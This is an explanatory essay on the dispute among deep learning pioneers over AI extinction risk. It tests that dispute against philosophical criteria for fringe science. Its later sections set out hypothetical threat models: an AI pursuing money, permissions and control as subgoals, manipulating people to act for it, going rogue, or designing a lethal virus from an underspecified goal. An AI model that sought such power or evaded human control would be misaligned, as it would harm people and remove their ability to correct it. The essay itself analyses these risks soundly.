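# The split among deep learning pioneers over AI extinction risk, and whether it fits the pattern of fringe science

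## Who are the four pioneers, and what exactly do they disagree about?

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng are computer scientists who helped make deep learning the leading method in artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2023 they have disagreed in public about whether AI could cause human extinction. Hinton and Bengio think the danger is real enough that governments should act on it, while LeCun and Ng call it science fiction. The four are old friends who mostly argued on the same side until shortly before the split. VentureBeat noted in late 2023 that, only a year earlier, Hinton and LeCun had both been answering critics who said deep learning had "hit a wall".

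### Four careers

Deep learning is a way for a computer to learn a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The program is a network of units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a new number. The weights start out random, so the output is nonsense at first. Training means giving the network an example, such as a photograph of a cat, measuring how far its output is from the right answer, and adjusting every weight slightly to reduce the error. After a huge number of these adjustments, the network can often handle examples that weren't in its training data.

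It is hard to work out how much each weight, many layers deep, contributed to the error. In 1986 Hinton, with David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams, showed that a procedure called backpropagation does this well enough for the inner layers to learn useful features on their own. LeCun built image networks that apply the same small set of weights across the whole picture, and by the end of the 1980s they could read handwritten digits. In 2003 Bengio and his colleagues published a neural network that learned to predict the next word of a text. Chatbot training still begins this way, on a vastly larger scale. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, which *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) describes as computer science's equivalent of the Nobel Prize.

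Ng did not share that award. He influenced the field more through building and teaching. He co-founded Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, in 2011, did pioneering work there on image recognition, and helped start the online course company Coursera. The four therefore don't have quite the same standing. Among the three Turing laureates, the split is two to one, and Forlini notes that LeCun is the only one who is not deeply concerned.

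The four now hold quite different roles. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks, and he won a share of the Nobel Prize in physics in 2024. The University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation* describes him as an emeritus professor there. *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (Bengio, 2023) lists Bengio as full professor at the University of Montreal and founder and scientific director of Mila, the AI institute in Quebec. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist for years and now chairs his own startup, AMI Labs. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he left Meta to build "world models" (systems that learn how their surroundings behave) at AMI Labs because he considers the language models behind today's chatbots a dead end. The U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists Ng as managing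 general partner of AI Fund, an investment firm. Bengio also gave evidence at that forum, which took place on 6 December 2023.

### The sentence that two of them signed

The clearest marker of the split is a one-sentence appeal by scientists and company heads, which the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published on 30 May 2023 (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). The Center's *Statement on AI Risk* declares that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and puts that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* counted more than 350 signers at the time, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

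Hinton is the first signatory of the statement and Bengio is the second. LeCun and Ng did not sign, and neither did any executive of Meta, then LeCun's employer. The organisers pointed out the absence of Meta executives in their announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*. Ng also argued against the statement on Twitter soon after it came out. According to Fox Business' *Coursera co-founder Andrew Ng argues AI poses no ‘meaningful risk’*, he said he did not share his peers' concerns.

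The sentence is probably vague on purpose. It gives no probability, date or account of how AI would kill anyone. Somebody who puts the risk at 1% could sign it, and so could somebody who puts it at 50%. Signers accept that the chance is too large to ignore. This is the core of the extinction warning, the claim that advanced AI has a non-negligible chance of causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. LeCun and Ng hold the near-zero view, that the chance is too small to deserve attention. Ng concedes that he cannot prove AI won't kill everyone, but he sees no plausible path by which it would.

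### Extinction, catastrophe and loss of control

People in this debate often conflate three outcomes. Extinction means that no humans are left alive. A catastrophe short of extinction kills or ruins people on a vast scale but leaves survivors, perhaps billions. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot stop or correct them.

None of these guarantees the others. If a terrorist group used an obedient AI system to design a virus that killed a third of the world's population, that would be a catastrophe without a loss of control, because the system would have done what its users asked. Humans could also lose control without anyone dying as a result, if AI systems came to run the economy and the armed forces and nobody could take the power back, but everyone went on living in reasonable comfort.

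Paul Christiano, formerly head of alignment at OpenAI (alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals people intend), also makes this distinction between losing control and mass death. In September 2026, he wrote that he expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, without better alignment, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. He was more cautious about deaths, writing that most people "could" die in that case. Someone might agree with him about losing control and still doubt that the deaths would follow.

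A person can also take one danger from AI seriously and reject another, as Ng does. He told the Senate that a hostile state might realistically use advanced AI to break into a regional bank with much weaker defences, but he called the risk of extinction by a rogue AI "vanishingly small". The EU's AI Act also separates these kinds of danger, but it does not adopt Ng's view. *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the Act's passage on systemic risks lists loss of control alongside such dangers as cyberattacks and help with biological weapons.

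The slang term p(doom), a person's probability that AI leads to extinction or a comparable disaster, blurs all of this. Axios describes "doom" as a catch-all for both misuse by bad actors and systems slipping out of human control, so two people with a p(doom) of 10% may fear quite different things.

### What each of them has estimated

Hinton usually gives a figure of 10 to 20%, but he has applied it to different risks. According to TechSpot, in an interview that CBS broadcast in April 2025, he used it for the chance of AI eventually taking control from humans. Digital Watch's *Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could destroy humanity* reports that at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas he used it for the chance of AI wiping out humanity. If both estimates are right, either a takeover nearly always ends in extinction, or a good part of the extinction risk comes from something else, such as engineered viruses.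 The simpler reading is that his estimate is too rough to distinguish the two outcomes.

Hinton was more definite about the outcome on the BBC programme *Newsnight* on 9 September 2026. That week Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at the AI company Anthropic, had put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Hinton said that 10% "seems a not unreasonable estimate", as quoted in Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). According to a longer account of the interview in 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026), a Chinese report based on *Business Insider*, Hinton also said that nobody knows how to make a proper estimate, though he thought it would be silly to say only 1%. He said he used to place the danger 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten years or less.

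A month later, Hinton played down the precision, telling the *Guardian* that he was pointing to a serious risk rather than predicting anything specific (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). He said you wouldn't get on a bus if you heard it had a 10% chance of crashing.

Bengio is harder to place on a scale. He signed the 2023 statement, which calls for making extinction risk a priority but doesn't estimate its probability. Later that year he wrote in Canada's *Globe and Mail* that the major risks of AI were keeping him up at night, again without giving a number.

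LeCun dismisses the danger without estimating how likely it is. In the interview with Forlini, published by *Fortune* on 1 October 2026, he said he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. Eleven days later he told an audience in Seoul that AI taking over the world is merely science fiction (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, in the Korean outlet iNews24).

Ng did calculate. In his evidence to the Senate forum, Ng (2023), in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, broke one disaster into three steps and guessed at each:

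- One of the world's top AI systems goes rogue and picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity: less than 0.1%.
- The other leading systems fail to notice it and raise the alarm or stop it: less than 1%.
- The rogue system gains the means to kill everyone, perhaps through nuclear weapons: less than 1%.

0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 gives a one in 10 million chance over the next hundred years. Ng added that at that rate, this cause would take about a billion years to wipe out humanity. He called the calculation hypothetical and some of its assumptions debatable. In September 2026 he told Bloomberg TV that the warnings were "much more science fiction than science".

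| Pioneer | Estimate | Date | Horizon | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | 10 to 20% | April 2025 | "Eventually" | AI takes control from humans | TechSpot |
| Hinton | 10% is "not unreasonable" | 9 September 2026 | Perhaps ten years or less | Human extinction | Semafor; 凤凰网 |
| Hinton | 10 to 20%, as a serious risk and not a prediction | October 2026 | The coming decades | AI wipes out humanity | Constantin |
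| Bengio | No percentage in the statement he signed | 30 May 2023 | None given | Human extinction | Center for AI Safety |
| LeCun | No number; not worried "at all" | 1 October 2026 | None given | AI wipes out humanity | Forlini |
| Ng | Less than 1 in 10 million | 6 December 2023 | 100 years | A rogue AI system causes extinction | Ng |

### How wide the gap is

Ten percent is a million times as large as one in 10 million, and Hinton's upper figure of 20% is two million times as large. Ng wrote "less than" before each of his three guesses, so these factors are minimums for the scenario he had in mind.

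Ng's three steps would multiply to Hinton's 10% if each had a probability of about 46%, since 0.46 × 0.46 × 0.46 is roughly 0.1. So a person could use Ng's method and reach Hinton's number without thinking that any single step is more likely than not. The millionfold gap between the two estimates comes from three smaller disagreements that multiply.

The comparison is still rough. Ng's figure covers a century, while Hinton's may cover ten years or a few decades. Matching the periods makes the gap wider: spread Ng's risk evenly over the hundred years and each decade gets one chance in 100 million, which is ten million times less than 10%. (An even spread is unrealistic, though. If there is a danger, it presumably bunches around the arrival of systems more capable than people.)

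The difference in definitions, by contrast, could explain part of the gap. Ng estimated the probability of a single scenario, in which one of the top systems goes rogue and the others fail to stop it. Hinton's figure covers any way that AI might wipe people out, and he has mentioned both cyberattacks and AI-made viruses. But even if there were a thousand separate routes to extinction, each as likely as Ng's, their combined probability would be at most one in 10,000, which is a thousand times smaller than 10%.

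Neither Hinton's number nor Ng's is a measurement, so the factor of a million between them deserves less trust than a gap of that size between two laboratory results. Hinton says nobody knows how to estimate the risk, and Axios writes that inside an AI lab, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Ng was mainly showing senators a method. Still, no adjustment for dates or definitions brings the two estimates close together. A 10% risk would make AI one of the most urgent problems in the world, while a government could reasonably leave AI alone if the risk were one in 10 million.

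Besides saying that Hinton's number is too high, LeCun and Ng call the warning science fiction, which places it outside science altogether. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, similarly said that Hinton's figure is "not grounded on science". Critics usually make that charge against fringe claims, which the mainstream of a field tends to reject outright. But two of the three people who shared the field's highest prize for deep learning support this warning, while the third ridicules it. This doesn't settle whether the warning is true, since both fringe and respectable claims can turn out right or wrong. Does a split of this kind fit what is known about fringe claims?

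## What makes a claim fringe?

A claim is fringe if people present it as scientific but the large majority of the relevant field rejects it and does not treat it as an open question. For example, enthusiasts give conference talks on the theory that the Earth is slowly expanding, but geologists don't argue about it. Because "fringe" in this sense describes how a field regards a claim, an outsider can find out whether a claim is fringe without being able to judge the claim itself.

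The philosopher Laura Gradowski (2024), in *Fringe Theories*, defends this neutral use of the word. She observes that scholars often use "fringe" to mean obviously false. She proposes instead to measure how fringe a theory is partly by its absence from its discipline's peer-reviewed journals, whether or not the theory is true.

### What fringe is not

Pseudoscience, of which astrology is the standard example, is the concept closest to fringe science. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science* (2008), Sven Ove Hansson discusses a definition under which a claim is pseudoscientific if it is not scientific and belongs to a doctrine whose main promoters try to present it as the most reliable knowledge on its subject. He uses an imaginary biochemist to show why the doctrine matters. If she runs sloppy experiments on many topics, she is doing bad science, but it becomes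 pseudoscience if she runs one after another and always interprets them as support for the same unaccepted idea about a muscle protein.

Calling a claim "pseudoscience" criticises how people support it, while calling it "fringe" describes how it is received. The two usually go together, but not always. Collins, Bartlett and Reyes-Galindo (2017), in *Demarcating Fringe Science for Policy*, studied fringe physics by interviewing its members and attending their conferences. They also discuss university parapsychology, the study of telepathy and similar powers, which has careful statistical experiments and peer-reviewed journals. Most scientists still ignore it because it has gone so long without a breakthrough.

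A minority view is one that most researchers in a field doubt but still consider a serious option. The physicist David Bohm's interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which particles always have definite positions and a wave guides them, is a minority view today. It used to have less standing. Collins and colleagues describe long periods when physicists did not consider the foundations of quantum theory respectable physics, and when journals wrongly dismissed Bohm and others.

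A speculative hypothesis is one that nobody has yet been able to test properly. One example is string theory, which models particles as tiny vibrating strings and has very sophisticated mathematics behind it. Physicists regularly publish on it even though, as Pigliucci points out in *The Demarcation Problem*, it has so far made no contact with new evidence.

In a live controversy, competent members of a field hold opposed views and regard the matter as unsettled. Biologists, for example, have argued for generations about how to define a species without dismissing their opponents as cranks. Ernst Mayr defined species by reproductive isolation (roughly, two populations are separate species if they don't interbreed), while others define them by common ancestry.

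These categories can overlap. People can have a live controversy about a speculative hypothesis, for instance, and most of them may doubt it too.

### Is there a line between science and pseudoscience?

Philosophers call the search for a line between science and non-science the demarcation problem, and it has had little success. Aristotle thought scientific knowledge was certain, but certainty no longer worked as a test once nineteenth-century thinkers accepted that any theory might need revising. In the twentieth century, Karl Popper suggested that a theory is scientific if it is falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it.

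The philosopher Larry Laudan objected in *The Demise of the Demarcation Problem* (1983) that Popper's criterion counts almost every crank as a scientist. A flat-Earther qualifies if he can name an observation, however improbable, that would change his mind. Laudan's list of those who would qualify also includes astrologers, Loch Ness monster hunters and "the-world-is-about-to-enders". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pseudoscience and the Demarcation Problem*, most philosophers who work on the problem now agree that Popper's criterion fails.

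Laudan's main argument goes further than Popper. He asks for a criterion that sorts the agreed cases correctly by identifying a difference in how well people can support their beliefs. The criterion must also give conditions that are both necessary and sufficient, because it takes a necessary condition to show that astrology isn't science and a sufficient one to show that physics is.

Laudan argues that every proposed criterion for separating science from pseudo-science fails. If science were whatever people have tested well, it would exclude the untested conjectures that physicists publish and include carpentry, since carpenters have excellent evidence that a mitre joint is stronger than a flush joint. He concludes that we should drop words like "pseudo-science" and ask what evidence there is for a claim. He also notes that people usually use these criteria to attack a rival camp.

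Pigliucci replies that Laudan asks for too much, because plenty of useful concepts have no necessary and sufficient conditions. Ludwig Wittgenstein's example was "game". Many games have a winner, but solitaire doesn't need one, and people still recognize it as a game. Pigliucci thinks the things we call "science" are also linked by overlapping similarities, and that claims can be more or less scientific. He rates them on empirical support and theoretical soundness. Particle physics is high on both, astrology is low on both, and string theory is theoretically sound but has little empirical support.

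Agreement about particular cases supports Pigliucci. Hansson finds nearly unanimous agreement that astrology, homeopathy and creationism are pseudosciences, even among philosophers who agree on almost nothing about the general criteria. There can be clear cases even if the border is blurry. But Laudan's advice still seems right for a disputed claim near the border. If two people already agree on all the evidence for it, they learn nothing more about whether it's true by deciding whether to call it unscientific.

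### The five features of the fringe pattern

If there is no single test, it makes sense to check how many of several features a claim has. Others have done this for pseudoscience, sometimes to excess. Hansson mentions a compilation of 70 criteria from 21 published lists. The five features below are a synthesis for the narrower task of recognising fringe claims, and no author named here proposes all five.

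1. Most of the field rejects the claim. This comes from Gradowski, for whom a fringe theory is one that most professional scientists don't take seriously.
2. Its defenders lack standing in the field. Gradowski includes relevant training in a list of norms that fringe theories tend to break.
3. The rejection followed an examination of the arguments. Collins and colleagues describe claims "past their sell-by date", which the mainstream once debated hotly and then let drop.
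4. The claim has failed tests, or its defenders let nothing count against it. Laudan supports the first half, since he says that most crank views are testable and have failed. Hansson supports the second, with criteria such as ignoring contrary observations and arranging tests that a theory can't fail.
5. Journals, institutions and public bodies do not treat the claim as an open question. Gradowski supplies the part about journals. Collins and colleagues supply the rest: they describe the separate organisations and outlets of fringe physics, and expect funders and policy-makers to follow the mainstream.

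When people say that "the mainstream rejects" a claim, they usually mean only that most experts disagree with it. That leaves out who those experts are, whether anyone has examined the arguments, and how the claim has done in tests. A large majority of a field could reject a new idea in its first week without having read the paper.

Low standing among a claim's defenders is probably the weakest sign that it is fringe. At a 2014 meeting of the Natural Philosophy Alliance, a group whose members mostly oppose Einstein's relativity, at least nine of the 23 listed presenters had doctorates in physics or a related subject, Collins and colleagues report. A handful held university posts. Nobel laureates have defended the theory that no virus causes AIDS, according to Gradowski. Metanexus' *Separating the Pseudo From Science* notes that doctrines now called pseudoscience also had elite support in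 the past. A claim with all the other signs is therefore still fringe even if it has a few distinguished supporters. But if a large share of a field's leaders support a claim, it's hard to say that the field has rejected it.

Establishing that a field examined a claim before rejecting it is also harder than it looks. When Collins asked gravitational-wave physicists why they had ignored a published paper attacking the basis of their work, they said that they had never heard of the author or the journal, and that the paper looked like typical cranky anti-relativity work. Those are reasonable shortcuts for busy people, but they don't involve examining the paper's argument. A scientist in *Automating the Horae* (2016), a study of how the physics preprint site arXiv handles outsiders, explains that a paper's style can also put off mainstream readers, regardless of its content.

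Fear can also stop scientists from revisiting a rejected claim. In *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, Price (2022) discusses cold fusion, which became controversial in 1989 when the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons claimed to have produced nuclear fusion at room temperature. He describes a "reputation trap", in which scientists who take a disreputable subject seriously risk their own reputations, so hardly anyone checks whether the field was right to reject it. Pigliucci, by contrast, sees cold fusion as a legitimate claim that failed its tests and turned into pseudoscience when a few people refused to give it up. Both could be partly right, because a field can have good reasons for rejecting a claim at first and still be bad at noticing if those reasons stop applying.

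Defenders' responses to criticism are easier to observe. Hansson compares a palaeontologist who has mistaken a dinosaur's thigh bone for a mammal's with a creationist who thinks that people lived alongside *Tyrannosaurus rex*. Both are wrong, but the palaeontologist will listen to colleagues and probably change her mind. Working scientists seem to use the word "pseudoscientist" in much the same way. *Who are you calling a pseudoscientist?*, in Times Higher Education, reports that when scientists at social events were asked to describe a pseudoscientist, they most often described a colleague who had published a crazy result and refused to correct it.

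### Homeopathy and the species debate

Homeopathy fits the pattern well. Homeopaths treat an illness with a substance that causes similar symptoms in a healthy person, and they dilute it enormously. A "30C" remedy has gone through thirty dilutions of one part in a hundred, which leaves one part in 10^60. A few grams of a typical substance contain about 10^22 molecules, so the remedy almost certainly contains none of it.

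Most medical scientists reject homeopathy, and they did so after examining the evidence. In 1988 *Nature* published the French immunologist Jacques Benveniste's evidence that water could keep a biological effect after extreme dilution, then sent investigators to his laboratory. The effect disappeared when the people measuring it didn't know which samples were which. Gradowski mentions this investigation as a case of debunking rather than genuine inquiry, though blinding is a normal precaution. In 2015 Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council reviewed the research and found no reliable evidence that homeopathy works for any condition.

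The other two features fit homeopathy less well. Some homeopaths are qualified doctors, Benveniste was a respected scientist, and medical journals still occasionally publish trials. But few researchers outside homeopathy regard its effectiveness as an open question, so it clearly has three of the features and mostly has the other two.

The debate over how to define a species has none of the five signs of a fringe claim. No majority of biologists has rejected either Mayr's definition or the ones based on ancestry, and highly respected people defend both. They have examined each other's arguments at length without settling the question. Mayr's definition has a known weakness, since bacteria don't reproduce sexually, but biologists discuss this openly instead of explaining it away. Journals publish many papers on the subject.

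Integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how a system combines information, is a more awkward case. In 2023 dozens of researchers, including respected neuroscientists and philosophers, signed a public letter calling it pseudoscience. They objected that the theory was untestable as a whole and that it implied an inactive grid of logic gates might be conscious. *Nature* reported an uproar. Gradowski describes this as a dispute between rivals who may not seriously doubt each other's expertise.

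The theory had respected defenders and appeared in the field's journals, so the letter alone could not make it fringe. The uproar suggests that the field hadn't settled the question. LeCun and Ng made a similar charge when they called the extinction warning science fiction, and that charge also needs checking against the rest of the pattern.

### Fringe claims that were true

A claim can be fringe and correct. In 1859 the naturalist Alexander von Middendorff proposed that birds navigate by sensing the Earth's magnetic field. Twenty years later, in *Nature*, the biologist August Weismann rejected the idea as absurd. Later experiments, such as giving a carrier pigeon a magnet, found no convincing effect because they weren't good enough. In 1966 Wolfgang Wiltschko and Friedrich Merkel used electric coils to shift magnetic north around some robins, and the robins changed direction to match. Gradowski,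 who tells this story, says scientists had dismissed the theory for over half a century.

She accepts that the vast majority of fringe theories seem to fail, or at least have not yet won acceptance. But she thinks this shows little, because a theory that scientists refuse to work on will have few results. This is a fair point about untested claims, but it doesn't apply to homeopathy, which has been tested in many trials.

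Fringe status is some evidence that a claim is false, and how strong that evidence is depends on how the field reached its verdict. If the extinction warning turns out not to be fringe, that is only fairly weak evidence that it is true, because most speculative hypotheses that respectable scientists discuss are presumably wrong.

### Which past cases should a warning be compared with?

One way to judge a new claim is to look at the base rate, which is how often similar claims have come true. The difficulty is deciding which claims count as similar. Suppose someone wants to estimate the chance that a new restaurant will close within a year. She could look at all restaurants in the country, restaurants on the same street, or restaurants with first-time owners. The new restaurant belongs to all three groups, and each may have a different closure rate. A group of past cases used for comparison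 is called a reference class, and the difficulty of choosing one is called the reference class problem.

A warning about a future technology has at least four plausible reference classes. If it belongs with fringe science, the base rate of being correct is very low. If it belongs with failed doomsday prophecies, the base rate looks like zero, although nobody would survive to record a correct prophecy of human extinction. Many of those prophecies also relied on scripture or revelation and had no physical mechanism, so it isn't obvious how much they have in common with engineers' warnings about a machine.

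Engineers' hazard warnings are very different, because they come true often enough that ignoring one is reckless. The night before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its boosters warned that cold could stop the rubber seals from working. The shuttle broke apart the next day. It is hard to say exactly how often such warnings come true, because people remember disasters better than false alarms. Disputed forecasts, such as economists' predictions of a recession, are probably somewhere in between.

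The choice of past cases can matter more than the evidence. In an invented example, one person starts from a base rate of one in 1,000 and another from one in five. Both then see the same evidence, which is ten times as likely to turn up if the warning is true as if it is false. The first person's probability rises to about 1%, and the second's to about 71%. Both have reasoned correctly, and they disagree only about which past cases to start from.

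Nobody has a neutral rule for choosing a comparison. It would also be circular to class the extinction warning with fringe claims and then cite their poor record as proof that it belongs there. A better guide is the kind of evidence behind the warning. Hansson points out that it can be legitimate to act against an environmental hazard when the evidence is valid but not yet sufficient, and contrasts this with an alleged hazard for which there is no valid evidence. By the same distinction, a technological warning with some valid evidence would be closer to *Challenger*, and one with none would be closer to the prophecies.

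### Can a forecast be fringe before anyone can test it?

Homeopathy is fringe partly because it has failed tests, whereas a forecast about the next few decades has not yet been tested. Laudan clearly thinks that a scientist who presents an untested conjecture is still doing science, even if the scientist isn't sure what a good test of it would be. This applies to LeCun and Ng as much as to Hinton and Bengio, since the view that the risk is near zero is also an untested forecast.

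Waiting won't quickly settle who is right about the risk. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of extinction in the next decade at 10% and another puts it at one in 10 million. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts. If the decade passes safely, the first forecaster had given that outcome a 90% chance and the second almost 100%. Somebody who began by trusting the two equally should then shift only slightly, to about 47% on the first being right and 53% on the second.

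An untested forecast can still be fringe if the method behind it has already failed. An astrologer's prediction of an earthquake next spring is fringe today because astrology has done badly in controlled tests and conflicts with much of physics. A lucky guess about the earthquake wouldn't make astrology respectable.

The extinction warning can't be fringe in quite the way that homeopathy is, because no one has been able to test the predicted event. It could be fringe in the way an astrologer's earthquake prediction is, if it rests on premises that computer scientists have good reason to reject. If the premises are reasonable but unproven, the warning is closer to string theory.

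## Why did Hinton and Bengio come to fear extinction?

For most of their careers, neither Hinton nor Bengio believed the warning that AI could cause human extinction. Both came to believe it in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and both have explained why. Readers can use their explanations to check whether the warning rests on premises that computer scientists have good reason to reject.

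### Hinton leaves Google

For decades Hinton thought he was working on something that might succeed a century later. When he saw *The Terminator* in the 1980s, it didn't bother him that its world-destroying AI was a neural network. He was pleased that somebody thought the technology was promising, according to Joshua Rothman's 2023 *New Yorker* profile. Brown writes in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton also long believed computer models were less powerful than the brain.

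In his last years at Google, Hinton tried to make AI more like a brain. He worked on chips that would store each weight in the physical properties of the hardware instead of as a number in a file. Such a machine might run on thirty watts instead of a megawatt, but nobody could copy what it had learned onto another machine. Hinton called this "mortal computing" because the knowledge would die with the chip. He gradually came to think, with some regret, that ordinary digital computers had the advantage.

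Chatbots made the danger seem urgent to Hinton. He had drafted a one-line reply to an interview request, "Fox News is an oxy moron", and asked ChatGPT to explain the joke. It answered that Fox News was fake news. When he pointed out the space before "moron", it added that Fox News was addictive, like the drug OxyContin. Hinton was astonished. He was also struck that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had far fewer connections than a human brain but seemed to know a thousand times as much as any person. The University of Toronto reports that he began warning about AI because of models like ChatGPT and Google's PaLM, and because digital systems are easy to copy.

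In June 2024 Hinton told the University of Edinburgh that he had left Google in 2023 "because I was old" and used the opportunity to warn people. Wanting to speak freely about the risks wasn't his only reason, so his departure is weaker evidence of alarm than the headlines implied. He said he focused on the threat to human existence because people already recognised the other dangers and many were dismissing this one as science fiction.

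Hinton didn't support every proposal for caution. In spring 2023, Bengio signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, but Hinton declined to sign because he thought China wouldn't stop.

### Bengio stops looking the other way

Bengio had already met the argument in 2019, when he read a draft of *Human Compatible*. In the book, the computer scientist Stuart Russell warns that people could lose control of machines more capable than themselves. In an August 2023 post, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio recalls that he understood the book intellectually but carried on as before. He thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, and that society would get many benefits from AI long before then. He had worked on the Montreal Declaration for responsible AI and wanted a ban on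 autonomous weapons, but he was, in his words, "looking the other way" on the possibility of catastrophe.

Bengio first looked for ChatGPT's mistakes, and he found some. Within a month or two, he was more impressed than reassured. The system had largely mastered language, which he hadn't expected, and GPT-4 was then clearly better at deliberate reasoning. He suspected that OpenAI had used more computing power and better data without changing anything fundamental. He had also spent over two years on his own method for improving reasoning in neural networks, which gave him some reason to think the remaining gap in reasoning could close. He cut his estimate of the time to human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

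Bengio then read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to build a controllable AI agent, meaning a system that takes actions to reach a goal instead of only answering questions. He says the change was painful because it made him question the value of his life's work, and he suggests that researchers naturally prefer arguments that spare them this. He warns that people on both sides, including himself, may be biased. Soon afterwards he chaired an international scientific report on AI safety, with a panel from 30 countries, the EU and the UN.

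### Hinton's argument about copies

Hinton's argument starts from the fact that a digital network's weights are just numbers. A company can load them onto thousands of machines, and each identical copy of the network can then learn from different data.

Suppose one weight is 0.50 in every copy. A copy reading law reports calculates that it would make fewer errors if the weight were 0.04 higher, while a copy reading chemistry papers calculates that it should be 0.02 lower. The machines average the two changes, and every copy raises the weight by 0.01, to 0.51. They repeat this for all the weights at once until each copy has learned something from both the law and the chemistry. Bengio, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (May 2023), points out that developers already train very large networks this way.

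People can't do this because no two brains have the same wiring. The strength of a connection in one person's head would be useless in another's, so a teacher has to talk and the student has to work out how to produce similar answers. Hinton calls education "a slow and painful process" in the abstract of his May 2023 Cambridge lecture (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture*, 2023).

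In an interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton says that digital copies with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits each time they share. (A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer.) A sentence carries about 100 bits, according to Stellar Moments' notes on one of his lectures. The ratio is ten billion, which fits his remark in the same notes that digital copies share information "billions of times more efficiently" than people. Bengio uses a figure of 39 bits a second for speech. At that rate, it would take about 800 years of non-stop talking to pass on a trillion bits.

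These figures count the bits sent, though, not the knowledge gained. Many of the weight changes are probably redundant, while a good sentence can change how a listener understands many things they already know. Someone who first hears that germs cause disease learns more than 100 bits' worth in any useful sense. The true advantage could easily be much smaller than ten billion, but even if it were a million times smaller, it would still be a factor of ten thousand.

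A better objection is that knowing more is different from being more intelligent. Copying helps a system collect experience, but it doesn't show that the system can learn much from a small amount of it. LeCun told Rothman that a teenager can learn to drive in about twenty hours, while self-driving cars had needed hundreds of thousands of hours of training. Hinton could reply that inefficient learning doesn't matter if ten thousand copies are doing it. This seems right for skills where data is plentiful, but less convincing for anything that can only be learned slowly, such as how a particular government will behave in a crisis.

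### Why would a clever machine want control?

Greater intelligence alone isn't dangerous, so Hinton's argument has a second step. A useful agent has to break its task into smaller goals, which he calls subgoals. To organise a conference, for instance, it has to get a budget and permission to spend it, then book a hall. Money, permissions and access to other computers would help with almost any task, so Hinton expects a capable system to work out that getting more control is a good subgoal whatever its main goal. It wouldn't need a body, because a system that had learned from all of human writing how to manipulate people could get them to act for it.

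This doesn't mean that every system will try to take over. Most people could also achieve more with more power, but very few attempt a coup, partly because they care about other things and partly because other people would stop them. Developers might be able to train an AI system to care about those things too, but people would find it much harder to stop a system far more capable than they are. Hinton's argument therefore depends on how well developers can shape what a system cares about. He told the University of Edinburgh that keeping superintelligent systems under control was "improbable, but maybe possible", and that nobody knew how to do it.

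### Bengio's argument, premise by premise

Bengio makes a similar case, but more formally, and he answers objections as he goes. His 2023 post defines a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans. He develops the case in his July 2024 essay, *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*.

He begins with the premise that human-level AI is possible, because the brain is a biological machine and people can in principle discover how it works. He adds that a computer that could learn as people do would soon surpass them, for much the same reasons as Hinton gives. Few scientists dispute that human-level AI is possible in principle. The serious objection is that this doesn't show how soon it could be built. People could always see from birds that flight was possible, but nobody built a working powered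 aeroplane until 1903.

Bengio replies that matching the best AI researchers would be enough to make AI dangerous, even if it couldn't match every human ability. A company that had trained one such system could run hundreds of thousands of copies, which might get from human-level AI to superintelligence within months. This assumes that a shortage of researchers is what holds progress back. If the shortage is in computing power for experiments, the copies would spend most of their time waiting to run them.

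The next premise is that such a system could have harmful goals, most simply because a person gave it those goals. Bengio imagines somebody with genocidal intentions getting hold of a recipe for a powerful AI agent, and he notes that users found ways around ChatGPT's restrictions within months. One objection is that everyone else would have powerful AI too, and decent people outnumber genocidal ones. Ng's calculation relies on this when he assumes that other systems would almost certainly notice a rogue one. Bengio answers that having more defenders doesn't help if attack is easier than defence. An attacker could prepare a biological weapon in secret and release it everywhere at once, before the defenders found a cure. Human armies mostly avoid such weapons because they could infect their own side, but they couldn't infect a machine.

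Harmful goals could also arise by accident. In Bengio's example, people ask an AI system to fix climate change, and it designs a virus to kill most of humanity because nobody specified clearly enough what counted as harm. This example is rather weak, because a system clever enough to design the virus would surely know that its users didn't want it, and today's language models are good at guessing what people mean.

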